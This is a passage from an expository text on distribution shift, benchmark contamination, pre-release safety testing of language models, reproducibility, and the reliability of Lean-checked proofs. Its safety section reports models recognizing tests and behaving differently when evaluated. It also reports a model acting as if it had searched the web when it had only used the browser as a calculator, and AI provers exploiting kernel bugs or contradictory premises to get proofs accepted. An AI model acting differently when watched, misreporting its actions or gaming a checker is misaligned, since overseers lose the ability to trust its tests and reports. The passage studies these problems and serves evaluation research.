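| Brightened images | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Low-contrast images | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' accuracy varied 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a network's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, the networks had similar average accuracy but made different mistakes. Two networks gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ImageNet images from the same categories.

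D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. Such predictors may rely on different features, and the old data contain too little information to favor the right ones. This is a milder, measurable version of the argument with the two worlds of papayas, and it is compatible with the lines that Miller and colleagues found. Their models varied widely in accuracy, so a line could fit very well overall and still be little help in telling apart 50 networks clustered around one point on it.

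The effect also appeared in a system intended for clinics. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random seed for their final stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of those images did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration for each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration for the fifth. So if a company retrains such a system with a new seed, earlier results for an unfamiliar camera may no longer apply, even if the system's standard test score is unchanged.

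Researchers have developed many training methods to make models more robust to shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven collections of images under equal conditions. Ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss, did as well as the best methods designed for shift. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier reported gains to inconsistent test procedures. Such experiments involve human choices at every step, and a method will look better than it is if its inventors tune it more carefully than its rivals.

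### Which findings hold for language models

The experiments on images mostly predate today's large language models, and the newer evidence confirms some of their findings. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared the losses of more than 6,000 saved versions of language models on different collections of text and questions. Instead of straight lines between accuracies, they found curves of the form

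> loss on test B − floor B ≈ K × (loss on test A − floor A)^κ

where the floors are the lowest losses that models of that type could reach with unlimited training, and K and κ are numbers fitted to the data. Changing the training text moved the models to a different curve. Changing the model's size or the settings of the optimizer had almost no effect, and even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different design, made little difference. Earlier studies of image models had likewise found that more varied training data was the one change that reliably improved robustness.

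A model's score can be unpredictable even when its loss is predictable. One Mamba model never did better than guessing on a set of hard science questions, although its loss on the correct answers followed the predicted curve. Loss can fall steadily for a long time before the model's top choice changes.

Other results agree more with D'Amour and colleagues. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on 128 examples from one data set and tested it on seven others. The scores below are for the largest model in each family after training on the SNLI data set. Guessing would score 50%.

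| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same source as the training data) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

A researcher who used only SciTail would conclude that OPT copes better with new data, and one who used only PAWS would conclude the opposite. Boglioni and colleagues followed each model through its training and subtracted from each score the part that the model's accuracy on the original task could predict. The remainders rose and fell together for some pairs of test sets and moved in opposite directions for others. This pattern varied between models and was no more regular in larger ones. The lines and curves seem to reflect a general skill that helps on many tests, and once that skill is taken out, success on one kind of new data is poor evidence of success on another.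 These models are small by 2026 standards and the study covers a single task, so it can't show whether the irregularity persists in the largest models.

Every new language model presents detectors of AI-written text with a new distribution that nobody could have described in advance. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested detectors trained on one model's writing against the writing of others. A detector trained on one model worked better on another when the two models' texts were harder to tell apart, with a correlation of 0.755. Measuring this similarity requires samples from both models, so it can't be used to predict how well a detector will work on a model that has not come out yet.

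The finding that old test sets remained fair despite years of reuse transfers least well to language models. People who tuned image classifiers saw only the test scores, but language models train on internet text, which can contain the test questions themselves. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, overlapped heavily with one training collection. In an experiment reported in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), adding three copies of six benchmarks to a model's training data raised its average score on them from 42.5% to 53.3%.

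Memorization can also reverse a ranking. *CoEval* (2026) trained a very small model to memorize 200 public science questions. The model scored 100% on them, while the much stronger GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%. Fresh questions serve the same purpose for language models as the rebuilt test sets did for image classifiers, but only until they enter a model's training data.

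### Safety tests as claims about new data

Before releasing a language model, developers test whether it deceives users, evades oversight or helps with crimes. They want to support the claim that the model will behave in use as it did in the tests. As with the street camera, this means predicting a rate on one distribution from a rate on another, and nobody can write down the distribution of next month's conversations. The tests also differ from ordinary use because developers deliberately choose difficult prompts.

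A camera's classifier has no way to respond to the fact of a test. A language model may pick up clues that it is in one and act differently. Take an imaginary model that misbehaves in 0.1% of the conversations it treats as tests and in 2% of the others. If it recognizes 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the two rates are

> in tests: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.12%
>
> in use: 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2% ≈ 1.9%

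The rate in use is sixteen times as high. Importance weighting could correct the estimate in principle, but only about ten of 1,000 tests would look like real use to the model, so the corrected figure would be nearly useless. The error can also go the other way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a test because it detects that its simulated actions have no consequences.

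In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from one of OpenAI's tests or from real use. It classified 98.9–100% of the records from each type of conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

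A model that can recognize tests when asked won't necessarily act on that recognition unasked. In alignment tests, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Some evidence suggests that such recognition changes behavior. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that earlier experiments on scheming found that this kind of reasoning can reduce a model's covert actions, and that removing it can increase them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes another study in which directly altering models' internal activity also changed safety-relevant behavior, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Researchers therefore can't apply one standard correction to all test results.

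Developers also can't rely on a model to say when it has noticed a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the model Beam mentioned testing about as often in safety evaluations as in real use, except in one evaluation of attempts to get around its rules. The report adds that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a linear classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models. Given one prompt of each kind, it would identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This alone does not show that the models represent the idea of a test, because the classifier could use any difference between the two sets of prompts.

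Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the shift itself. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 types of misbehavior in these replies to forecast how often each would occur after release. Once the model was released, the same graders measured the actual rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations.

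The model's signs of recognizing a test were much closer to those in real use, within a factor of 2.6 on all three measures. The forecasts were informative but uneven:

- For misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. Where a comparison with OpenAI's conventional tests was possible, the figures were 92% and 54%.
- For GPT-5.4, they were not significantly better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many of the rates had in fact changed little.
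- The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned cases where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation software and the real product. The camera example assumed that the installed camera runs the classifier the developers tested, and a similar assumption failed here. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less, although outside researchers limited to older public conversations should expect larger errors. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

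The method is weakest for rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. A million conversations without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about three per million, and a popular product could have thousands of failures at that rate. Testers look for such failures by constructing dangerous situations, but the model may then recognize that it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) observes that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not perform yet. A well-informed model could suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic its surroundings.

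### How far published experiments can be trusted

A proof that passes Lean's kernel once will pass again, but an experiment in a paper may depend on missing code, an unreported setting or luck. In July and August 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data, and the research platform AlphaXiv held a public challenge, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, to test whether published results could be reproduced. The organizers instructed AI coding agents to reproduce the major claims of every paper from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. Participants published a logbook for each attempt, and an automated judge graded it claim by claim (Hugging Face, 2026).

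*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, a post by Abid, reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. They had extracted 35,908 claims from these papers.

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| All claims reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Conflicting results from independent teams | 242 (11%) |

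These categories overlap, and none of them measures how many papers are true or false. Papers averaged 16 claims each, so having at least one verified claim is an easy standard to meet. The other 49% did not all fail, because many attempts were inconclusive for lack of code or data, or because the agents could run only a small version of the experiment. Judging errors may also inflate the 23%. If every paper had 16 sound claims and the judge wrongly rejected 1.6% of them independently, about 23% of papers would have at least one rejection. On review, some of the claimed falsifications were wrong.

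Conflicting results can also both be right. In a Hugging Face discussion, one participant described how one team had tested the endpoint of a range and another had tested its interior. The judge had graded each logbook on its own evidence, so each verdict applied to that logbook and not to the paper.

Other errors were real, and some authors have confirmed them and begun corrections. The confirmed errors include a flawed theorem about robustness, which an attempt to formalize the proof could have exposed. In another case, the loss function in the theory differed from the one in the code, so even a correct proof would have been about a different algorithm. Some counterexamples appeared only in runs longer than the original experiments. In one case, filler tokens, which make texts equally long for processing, had distorted the scores, a measurement error that Lean would not have found.

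Rerunning a paper's experiment mainly checks whether the reported procedure produces the reported result. It provides little evidence about new data unless the experimenters collect some. Recht and colleagues mostly ran the original code or used the original trained networks, and would have confirmed many of the published scores on the old images. They found the 11-point drop because they also tested on new images.

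### From tested shifts to untested ones

A new hospital is one example of a distribution shift, however many tissue samples it supplies, so the sample size for a claim about hospitals in general is the number of hospitals.

The rank argument behind conformal prediction gives an idea of what such a sample can support. If developers have tested a model at k hospitals and the next one is exchangeable with them, then, leaving ties aside,

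> probability that the next hospital has the lowest accuracy so far = 1/(k + 1)

With seven hospitals this is 12.5%, and getting it down to 5% takes 19 hospitals. The calculation gives no lower bound on the accuracy, and it now assumes that hospitals, rather than images, are exchangeable.

That premise is doubtful for most collections of benchmarks. Boglioni and colleagues used seven test sets, some of which researchers had built to expose weaknesses in earlier models, so a new user's sentences are not another draw from the same source. The safety forecasts have a different problem because they cover too few releases. They include 60 combinations of model and misbehavior but only three releases, and the combinations within a release share the same software and users. Even if the next release is exchangeable with those three, there is a 25% chance that its largest error will exceed all of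 theirs. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about models with substantially new abilities to act, such as access to new tools.

Experimenters can sometimes make the premise true by choosing the hospitals at random from a complete list, as the city did with its archive of images. The result then applies to every hospital on the list, with the equipment it had during the test. It does not cover a scanner that goes on sale next year, unless there is reason to believe that it differs from the old scanners no more than they differed from each other.

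## Whether the checker and the formal statement can be trusted

Untested claims about hospitals always leave some doubt, and a theorem that Lean has accepted can leave some too. Readers usually want to know whether a claim in a paper is true, and Lean's acceptance of a formal statement establishes this only if the checker is sound and the statement matches the paper's claim.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. It soon withdrew three, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) what to ask about such code:

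1. Does the formal statement match the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had answered all four questions by mid-November.

### Formal statements with a different meaning

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the mistaken statement without a warning. With Mathlib loaded, it also accepts a proof that the statement is false:

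```lean
theorem not_fermat :
    ¬ ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

This mistake would do little harm in a finished project, because nobody could complete a proof of the false statement unless the kernel had a bug. A true statement that is weaker than the intended claim, like Coretto's early lasso bound, is more dangerous. Fermat's Last Theorem stated only for n = 4, a case Fermat proved himself, would be another example.

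According to Buzzard, the Lean code for around 38 of some 290 OpenAI results (about 13%) doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published some formalizations before they were complete. One of the papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves one of the paper's corollaries, which Buzzard considers impressive, but not the conjecture itself.

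Anyone who knows Lean can find the mistake in the Fermat statement by reading one line. When Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions, a reader may have to read thousands of lines to check a statement. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The meaning of that formal theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

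Buzzard considers the proof by Axiom's system the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct. The proof is good evidence against mistakes such as a definition that describes the wrong group, because the right group would then be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But it doesn't rule out a definition so loose that it covers extra groups, since that would only make the theorem easier to prove.

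Even experts make mistakes in short statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean versions of the main results of 50 papers from one of the top journals in pure mathematics. They reviewed every statement in depth, then had AI models search for remaining errors and checked what the models found.

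| Result of the AI audit | Papers |
|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
| The paper had left out an assumption that its theorem needs | 7 |
| The Lean statement had a mistake | 11 |

After expert review, 22% of the formal statements still had a mistake. The team had started with the easiest statements to formalize, and harder ones may well have more mistakes. Nobody has found another mistake in the corrected collection since it came out. By October 2, 2026, people had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements, so it is very unlikely that any of those 40 is false, though some could still be too weak.

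The papers' own omissions were nearly all trivial. One theorem bounds a probability by a multiple of log ℓ, where ℓ is a whole number that describes the problem. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0, but the probability is always positive, so the theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2. Another theorem fails for polynomials with no variables. Mathematicians in the field assume such conditions without thinking, but a literal translation into Lean leaves them out and is therefore false. Browning and colleagues also found that authors often don't mention that a function must be measurable, or which of several definitions of a "solution" they mean.

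The AI models did well in this audit, although the agents that Zhang, Lee and Liu used had failed to recognize that three statements were false. The Annals team still had people review every finding before changing anything.

Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind collection that consists mainly of open problems, had 3,604 formal statements on the same date, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations. This 14% ratio is not an error rate, because one statement may need several fixes and nobody has counted the mistakes that remain. Open problems are also harder to formalize correctly than proved theorems, because they have no finished proof to show that the statement is at least true.

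A correct formal statement doesn't help readers who see only an inaccurate summary of it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a check of 26 Lean files behind an AI-written website. Six kernels accepted all the files. But AI agents that compared the files with the web pages found and corrected 13 passages that claimed more than the files prove, and left another 20 for later. In most of those 20, the page presents a result about a file's own definition as a fact about the thing the definition stands for. Calling a real number `risk` and then drawing conclusions about a predictor would be the same mistake.

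### Premises that contradict each other

A formal statement can match a paper exactly and still have no content. According to the following theorem, every predictor has a risk of zero:

```lean
theorem perfect_predictor (risk gap : ℝ)
    (h1 : gap > 0)
    (h2 : ∀ eps : ℝ, eps > 0 → gap ≤ eps) :
    risk = 0 := by
  linarith [h2 (gap / 2) (by linarith)]
```

The kernel accepts the proof, and `#print axioms` lists only Lean's standard axioms. An author might write these premises to mean that the gap between risk and training error is always positive but becomes as small as we like with enough data. In the code, however, `gap` is a single number. If we take `eps` to be half of it, the second premise gives gap ≤ gap/2, which is impossible for a positive number. The premises therefore contradict each other, and because anything follows from a contradiction, the same proof would work with the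 conclusion `risk = 7`.

To repair the statement, the author has to let the gap depend on the number of examples, n, and assume that for every positive `eps` some n makes the gap at most `eps`. A gap of 1/(n + 1) satisfies both new premises, so they can't contradict each other.

Giving an example in this way is the simplest test for contradictory premises, and authors can include it in their Lean code as a separate theorem. The example should also resemble the cases the theorem is meant to cover. If the author had repaired the original statement by deleting `h1`, a gap of zero would satisfy the remaining premise, but the theorem could never apply to a predictor whose risk exceeds its training error.

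A contradiction among the premises of a theorem can be hard to see when there are twenty of them. AI provers increase the danger, because using the contradiction can be the shortest way to prove the theorem, and the kernel accepts that proof like any other.

### Compiling the code and fixing the statement in advance

Answering Buzzard's question about whether the code compiles can require a very large computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine Anthropic provided, which had 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because code from an AI system could in theory delete a user's files.

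The result of a check also depends on the version of Lean. Two of the 26 files that Artificial Wasteland describes no longer compiled under the latest release in November 2026. Eight theorems in other files used one more standard axiom than before, though nobody had edited them. The change was harmless, because Lean's library had begun to supply a different proof of a basic fact. Anyone who reports that a file compiles should name the Lean version.

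Checking whether the code proves the theorem as stated requires reading the definitions behind the theorem as well as its line in the file. If the file defined the risk of every predictor to be 0, then `risk h ≤ eps` would look like a learning guarantee but have a one-line proof for any positive `eps`. Lean's instructions for validating proofs distinguish honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the user or exploit bugs. They put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. A proof can belong there without any bad intentions if training rewarded the AI system for any proof that Lean accepts.

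For such proofs, the instructions recommend comparator, a program listed on Reservoir. The person who wants the theorem writes the formal statement in one file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and lists the axioms that a proof may use. The AI system supplies a second file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator checks the second file against the first, so it would reject a proof that redefined the risk. The person still has to check that the first file and everything it imports mean what they should.

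### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, the kernel itself accepted a false result, an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Ramana Kumar published the apparent disproof on July 25 as a Lean file, which was produced with the help of AI and contained no `sorry`.

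De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the original proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour and released a corrected version that day.

De Moura describes the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Only a program that sent a definition directly to the kernel could exploit it, because in ordinary use the software that passes definitions to the kernel would have caught the error first.

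This makes it unlikely that the bug affected proofs people wrote by hand, but it is less reassuring about AI-generated proofs. If the kernel is correct, it doesn't matter where a proof came from. If it has a bug, a system that tries millions of ways to get a proof accepted is much more likely to find it than a mathematician who is only trying to prove a theorem.

Kumar's file also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. nanoda made the check that was missing from the official kernel, but the version that accepted the file was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which Bailey's project had just fixed. The false proof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, therefore advises anyone who must guard against malicious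 proofs to update nanoda as well.

That summer, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found several more programming mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the August fixes. Some of the bugs could have misled even users of comparator, unless they also ran an external kernel such as nanoda. The September release fixed three more soundness problems that AI testing had found, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

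### Independent and verified kernels

Rechecking a proof with a second kernel helps only if the two kernels have different faults. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author had copied the design of that part. Two separately written kernels give strong protection against honest mistakes, since a mistake would have to get past both. They give weaker protection against a system that searches for bugs, as Kumar's file demonstrated, but such a system needs an exploitable bug in each kernel and a single proof that uses both.

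Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second kernels justify the large amount of memory Lean needs to store complete proofs for rechecking. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that the main kernel had missed, and nanoda had also failed to catch the false disproof. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the other bugs that Selsam had found. This answers part of the objection by showing that nanoda would have rejected proofs that exploited those bugs, though it was Selsam's search that found them.

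Paulson would prefer a smaller kernel. Lean's kernel contains the rules for building new types of data, and the July bug occurred in that part. In proof assistants such as HOL Light, developers derive these constructions from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, so a mistake there can't lead to a contradiction. Paulson admits that the derivations are laborious and that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had soundness bugs too. His argument is strong for someone starting from nothing, but a project that moved from Lean to HOL Light would lose Mathlib, and with it most of the definitions and theorems that formal learning theory relies on.

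In October 2026, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean comes with four additional kernels, and that one command rechecks a project with all of them. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

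The consistency proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. It has to assume something of this sort, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency. The argument is also circular in practice, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. Other kernels can recheck that proof, which makes a shared mistake less likely.

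Even a correct kernel can give wrong results if the compiler that builds it has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The Rust compiler is unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's, so a proof that passes both versions is unlikely to have been accepted because of a compiler bug.

The largest projects are the hardest to recheck. De Moura mentions a repository with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of using external kernels can't handle projects that large. Most of these very long proofs come from AI systems, and those are the proofs for which extra checks would be most useful.

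The logic behind all these kernels is more reliable than the programs. Hales defends it by comparing it with set theory, which mathematicians have trusted for a century. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a paradox in the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Set theory avoids the paradox with axioms that don't allow such a set, and type theory, on which Lean is based, makes the definition a syntax error. Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 that set theory and type theory can each be translated into the other, provided set theory includes an extra axiom about very large infinite sets.

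Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove that a statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, such as the Collatz conjecture, is provable in Lean's logic exactly when it is provable in set theory with infinitely many of these large sets. A mathematician who accepts that theory therefore has no reason to distrust Lean's logic on such statements.

Hales is more worried about the programs. According to Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, Hales asks how anyone could prove that an AI system hadn't left a hidden flaw in the kernel after searching it for flaws. The question also applies to con-leche, since AI wrote it. Con-leche's consistency proof partly answers the question, because it covers both deliberate and accidental flaws in the algorithm. The proof doesn't cover the compiler, and people still have to read the formal statement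 of the consistency theorem.

### The Navier–Stokes theorem and its written proof

Even if the formal statement is right and every kernel is sound, Lean may not have checked the proof in the paper. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that a smooth fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can stop being smooth after a finite time under a suitable outside force, and it published a paper and a Lean formalization. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two and found that they prove some of the intermediate results differently.

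They introduce the problem with a much simpler example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. It is true that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, but their deliberately wrong proof uses the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into Lean. The model returned a correct proof based on the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only this result could easily conclude that the original proof was correct.

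An AI usually revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. This process is likely to produce a Lean proof that departs from the written one, because no step checks whether the Lean proof follows it. If the written proof contains an error, the AI can get its code accepted only by departing from that proof.

One of the differences in the Navier–Stokes proof concerns an equation in which F is a known function that repeats in two directions, and one has to solve for another function. The proof needs a limit on the size of the solution and its first m derivatives:

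> paper: at most a constant × the size of F and its first m + 4 derivatives
>
> Lean: at most a constant × the size of F and its first m + 5 derivatives

The paper's argument for four extra derivatives runs as follows:

1. Write F as a sum of waves with different frequencies. Solving the equation can multiply a wave of frequency r by as much as a constant times r.
2. Four extra derivatives of F make its waves shrink like 1/r⁴. After the multiplication, the terms that one has to add up shrink like 1/r³.
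3. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near r grows in proportion to r. The total therefore behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite.

The Lean proof uses a fifth derivative, so its terms shrink like 1/r⁴ and their sum is also finite. The paper's estimate is stronger because it assumes less about F, but the Lean proof establishes the main theorem without it.

The other difference is larger. To show that two solutions of the equations must be equal, the paper bounds a quantity that involves the pressure. Its bound depends on the size of the difference between the two solutions. The bound in Lean also depends on how steeply that difference changes from place to place, and neither bound follows easily from the other. The paper cites a published theorem here, while the Lean proof uses a different argument that needs only a simpler fact.

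Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. They object to treating the code as a check of the written argument, which they think should go through the same peer review as any other. They are right on this narrow point, as the polynomial example proves.

How much the point counts against OpenAI depends on what OpenAI claimed to have formalized. It described its code as "Lean 4 formalizations of the results presented in" its papers. That description is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but not if it includes every numbered estimate. Buzzard's questions in the Xena Project post are about the main theorem, so code can pass all four even when its lemmas differ from the paper's.

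Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is extremely hard in general. It requires resolving ambiguities in the text, which they prove is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so none can translate every text faithfully. But someone may well be able to translate a particular paper faithfully, just as people often prove that a particular program stops.

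The differences don't affect whether the main theorem is true, but anyone who wants to use a step of the paper elsewhere has to account for them. Only the written argument supports the estimate with four extra derivatives, and the Lean version needs five. The Rademacher bound has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its last term is twice as large in Lean as in the textbook.

Some mathematicians would want to check the written proof even if nobody ever reused it. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority, though Friedman does believe such theorems. Friedman argues that mathematicians develop their understanding by trying to refute a claim and seeing why they can't. This argument is easier to accept than De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's case against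 unread verifications, because Friedman grants that Lean can settle whether a theorem is true and denies only that this replaces studying the proof.

AI can help compare a paper with its formalization. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages they suspected, it described each discrepancy in just over three minutes. They still had to confirm its answers by reading both proofs, which they call delicate and very time-consuming.

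## Checking AI-written results in learning and optimization theory

AI systems now prove theorems about the kinds of algorithms that train them, and many of these theorems come with Lean code. One such theorem settled, up to logarithmic factors, an optimization question that had been open since 1996. Kerger (2026), in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, credits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with solving the problem.

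### Minimizing a function from its values

An engineer who tests wing designs in a simulator may learn only one number from each run, such as the drag. Without a gradient, the engineer doesn't know which change to the design would reduce the drag fastest. If each run takes hours, it matters how many runs the optimizer needs.

In the mathematical version, an unknown convex function f assigns a value to every point of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Its values at any two points differ by at most the distance between them. An algorithm chooses a point, learns the exact value of f there, and then chooses the next point. The algorithm must find a point where f is within ε of its minimum.

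If the algorithm also received gradients, it would need on the order of d queries for an ε proportional to 1/√d. A gradient has d components, and estimating them takes about d function values, so one might expect a method without gradients to need about d² values. In 1996 Protasov published a method that needs roughly that many, apart from logarithmic factors. But the best lower bound was still of order d, so a much faster method might have existed. Kerger's theorem rules this out for deterministic algorithms, which never make random choices. For some positive constant c and all large d,

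> queries needed for accuracy 10⁻⁷/√d ≥ c · d² / ln(d + 1)

### An adversary that has not chosen its function

The proof uses an adversary who answers the queries without having decided on a function. An opponent in a guessing game could do the same by claiming to have picked a number from 1 to 1,024 but always giving the yes-or-no answer that leaves more numbers possible. Each question rules out at most half of the remaining numbers, so after nine questions at least two remain, and you can't know which one is right.

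Kerger's adversary plays this game with functions of the form

> f(x, z) = the largest of ½xᵢ + wᵢ·z, for i from 1 to m

Here m is d/2, x is the first half of the coordinates, and z is the second half. The hidden vectors w₁ to wₘ each have m components. For each hidden vector, the adversary keeps a set of the vectors that are still possible.

1. At the start, every set is a small ball in m dimensions.
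2. The adversary answers each query so that at most one set loses a dimension. Every other set keeps all its dimensions and loses at most a share 1/(4m) of its volume.
3. Choosing any one vector from each set gives a function that agrees with all the answers so far.
4. The sets have m² dimensions in total. If the algorithm has made at most m²/(100(1 + ln m)) queries, at least half of the sets are still large. The adversary can then find two functions that agree with every answer but have their lowest points more than 1/600 apart.
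5. A deterministic algorithm returns the same point for both functions, so for one of them it is more than 1/1,200 away from the lowest point.

At any given distance from its lowest point, each of these functions exceeds its minimum by at least (distance)²/(4√m). The algorithm's error is therefore at least 1/(5,760,000√m), which is more than 10⁻⁷/√d. The logarithm appears because the sets lose volume along with dimensions.

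### From the lower bound to a practical optimizer

With the proof's constants, the bound barely limits optimizers on small problems. For d = 1,000 it requires about 350 queries, fewer than one per dimension. For d = 1,000,000 it requires about 177 million, but only from an algorithm that must come within 10⁻¹⁰ of the minimum on every function in the class, and most engineers would accept a much larger error.

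The proof covers only deterministic algorithms because the adversary adapts its answers to the queries, while a randomized algorithm may ask different questions each time it runs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, solved this problem by drawing the function at random before the algorithm starts. A randomized algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones, so if all of those are likely to fail on the random function, it is too. For a small enough ε and large d, they proved

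> queries needed ≥ c · d · min(d, 1/ε²) / ln(min(d, 1/ε²))

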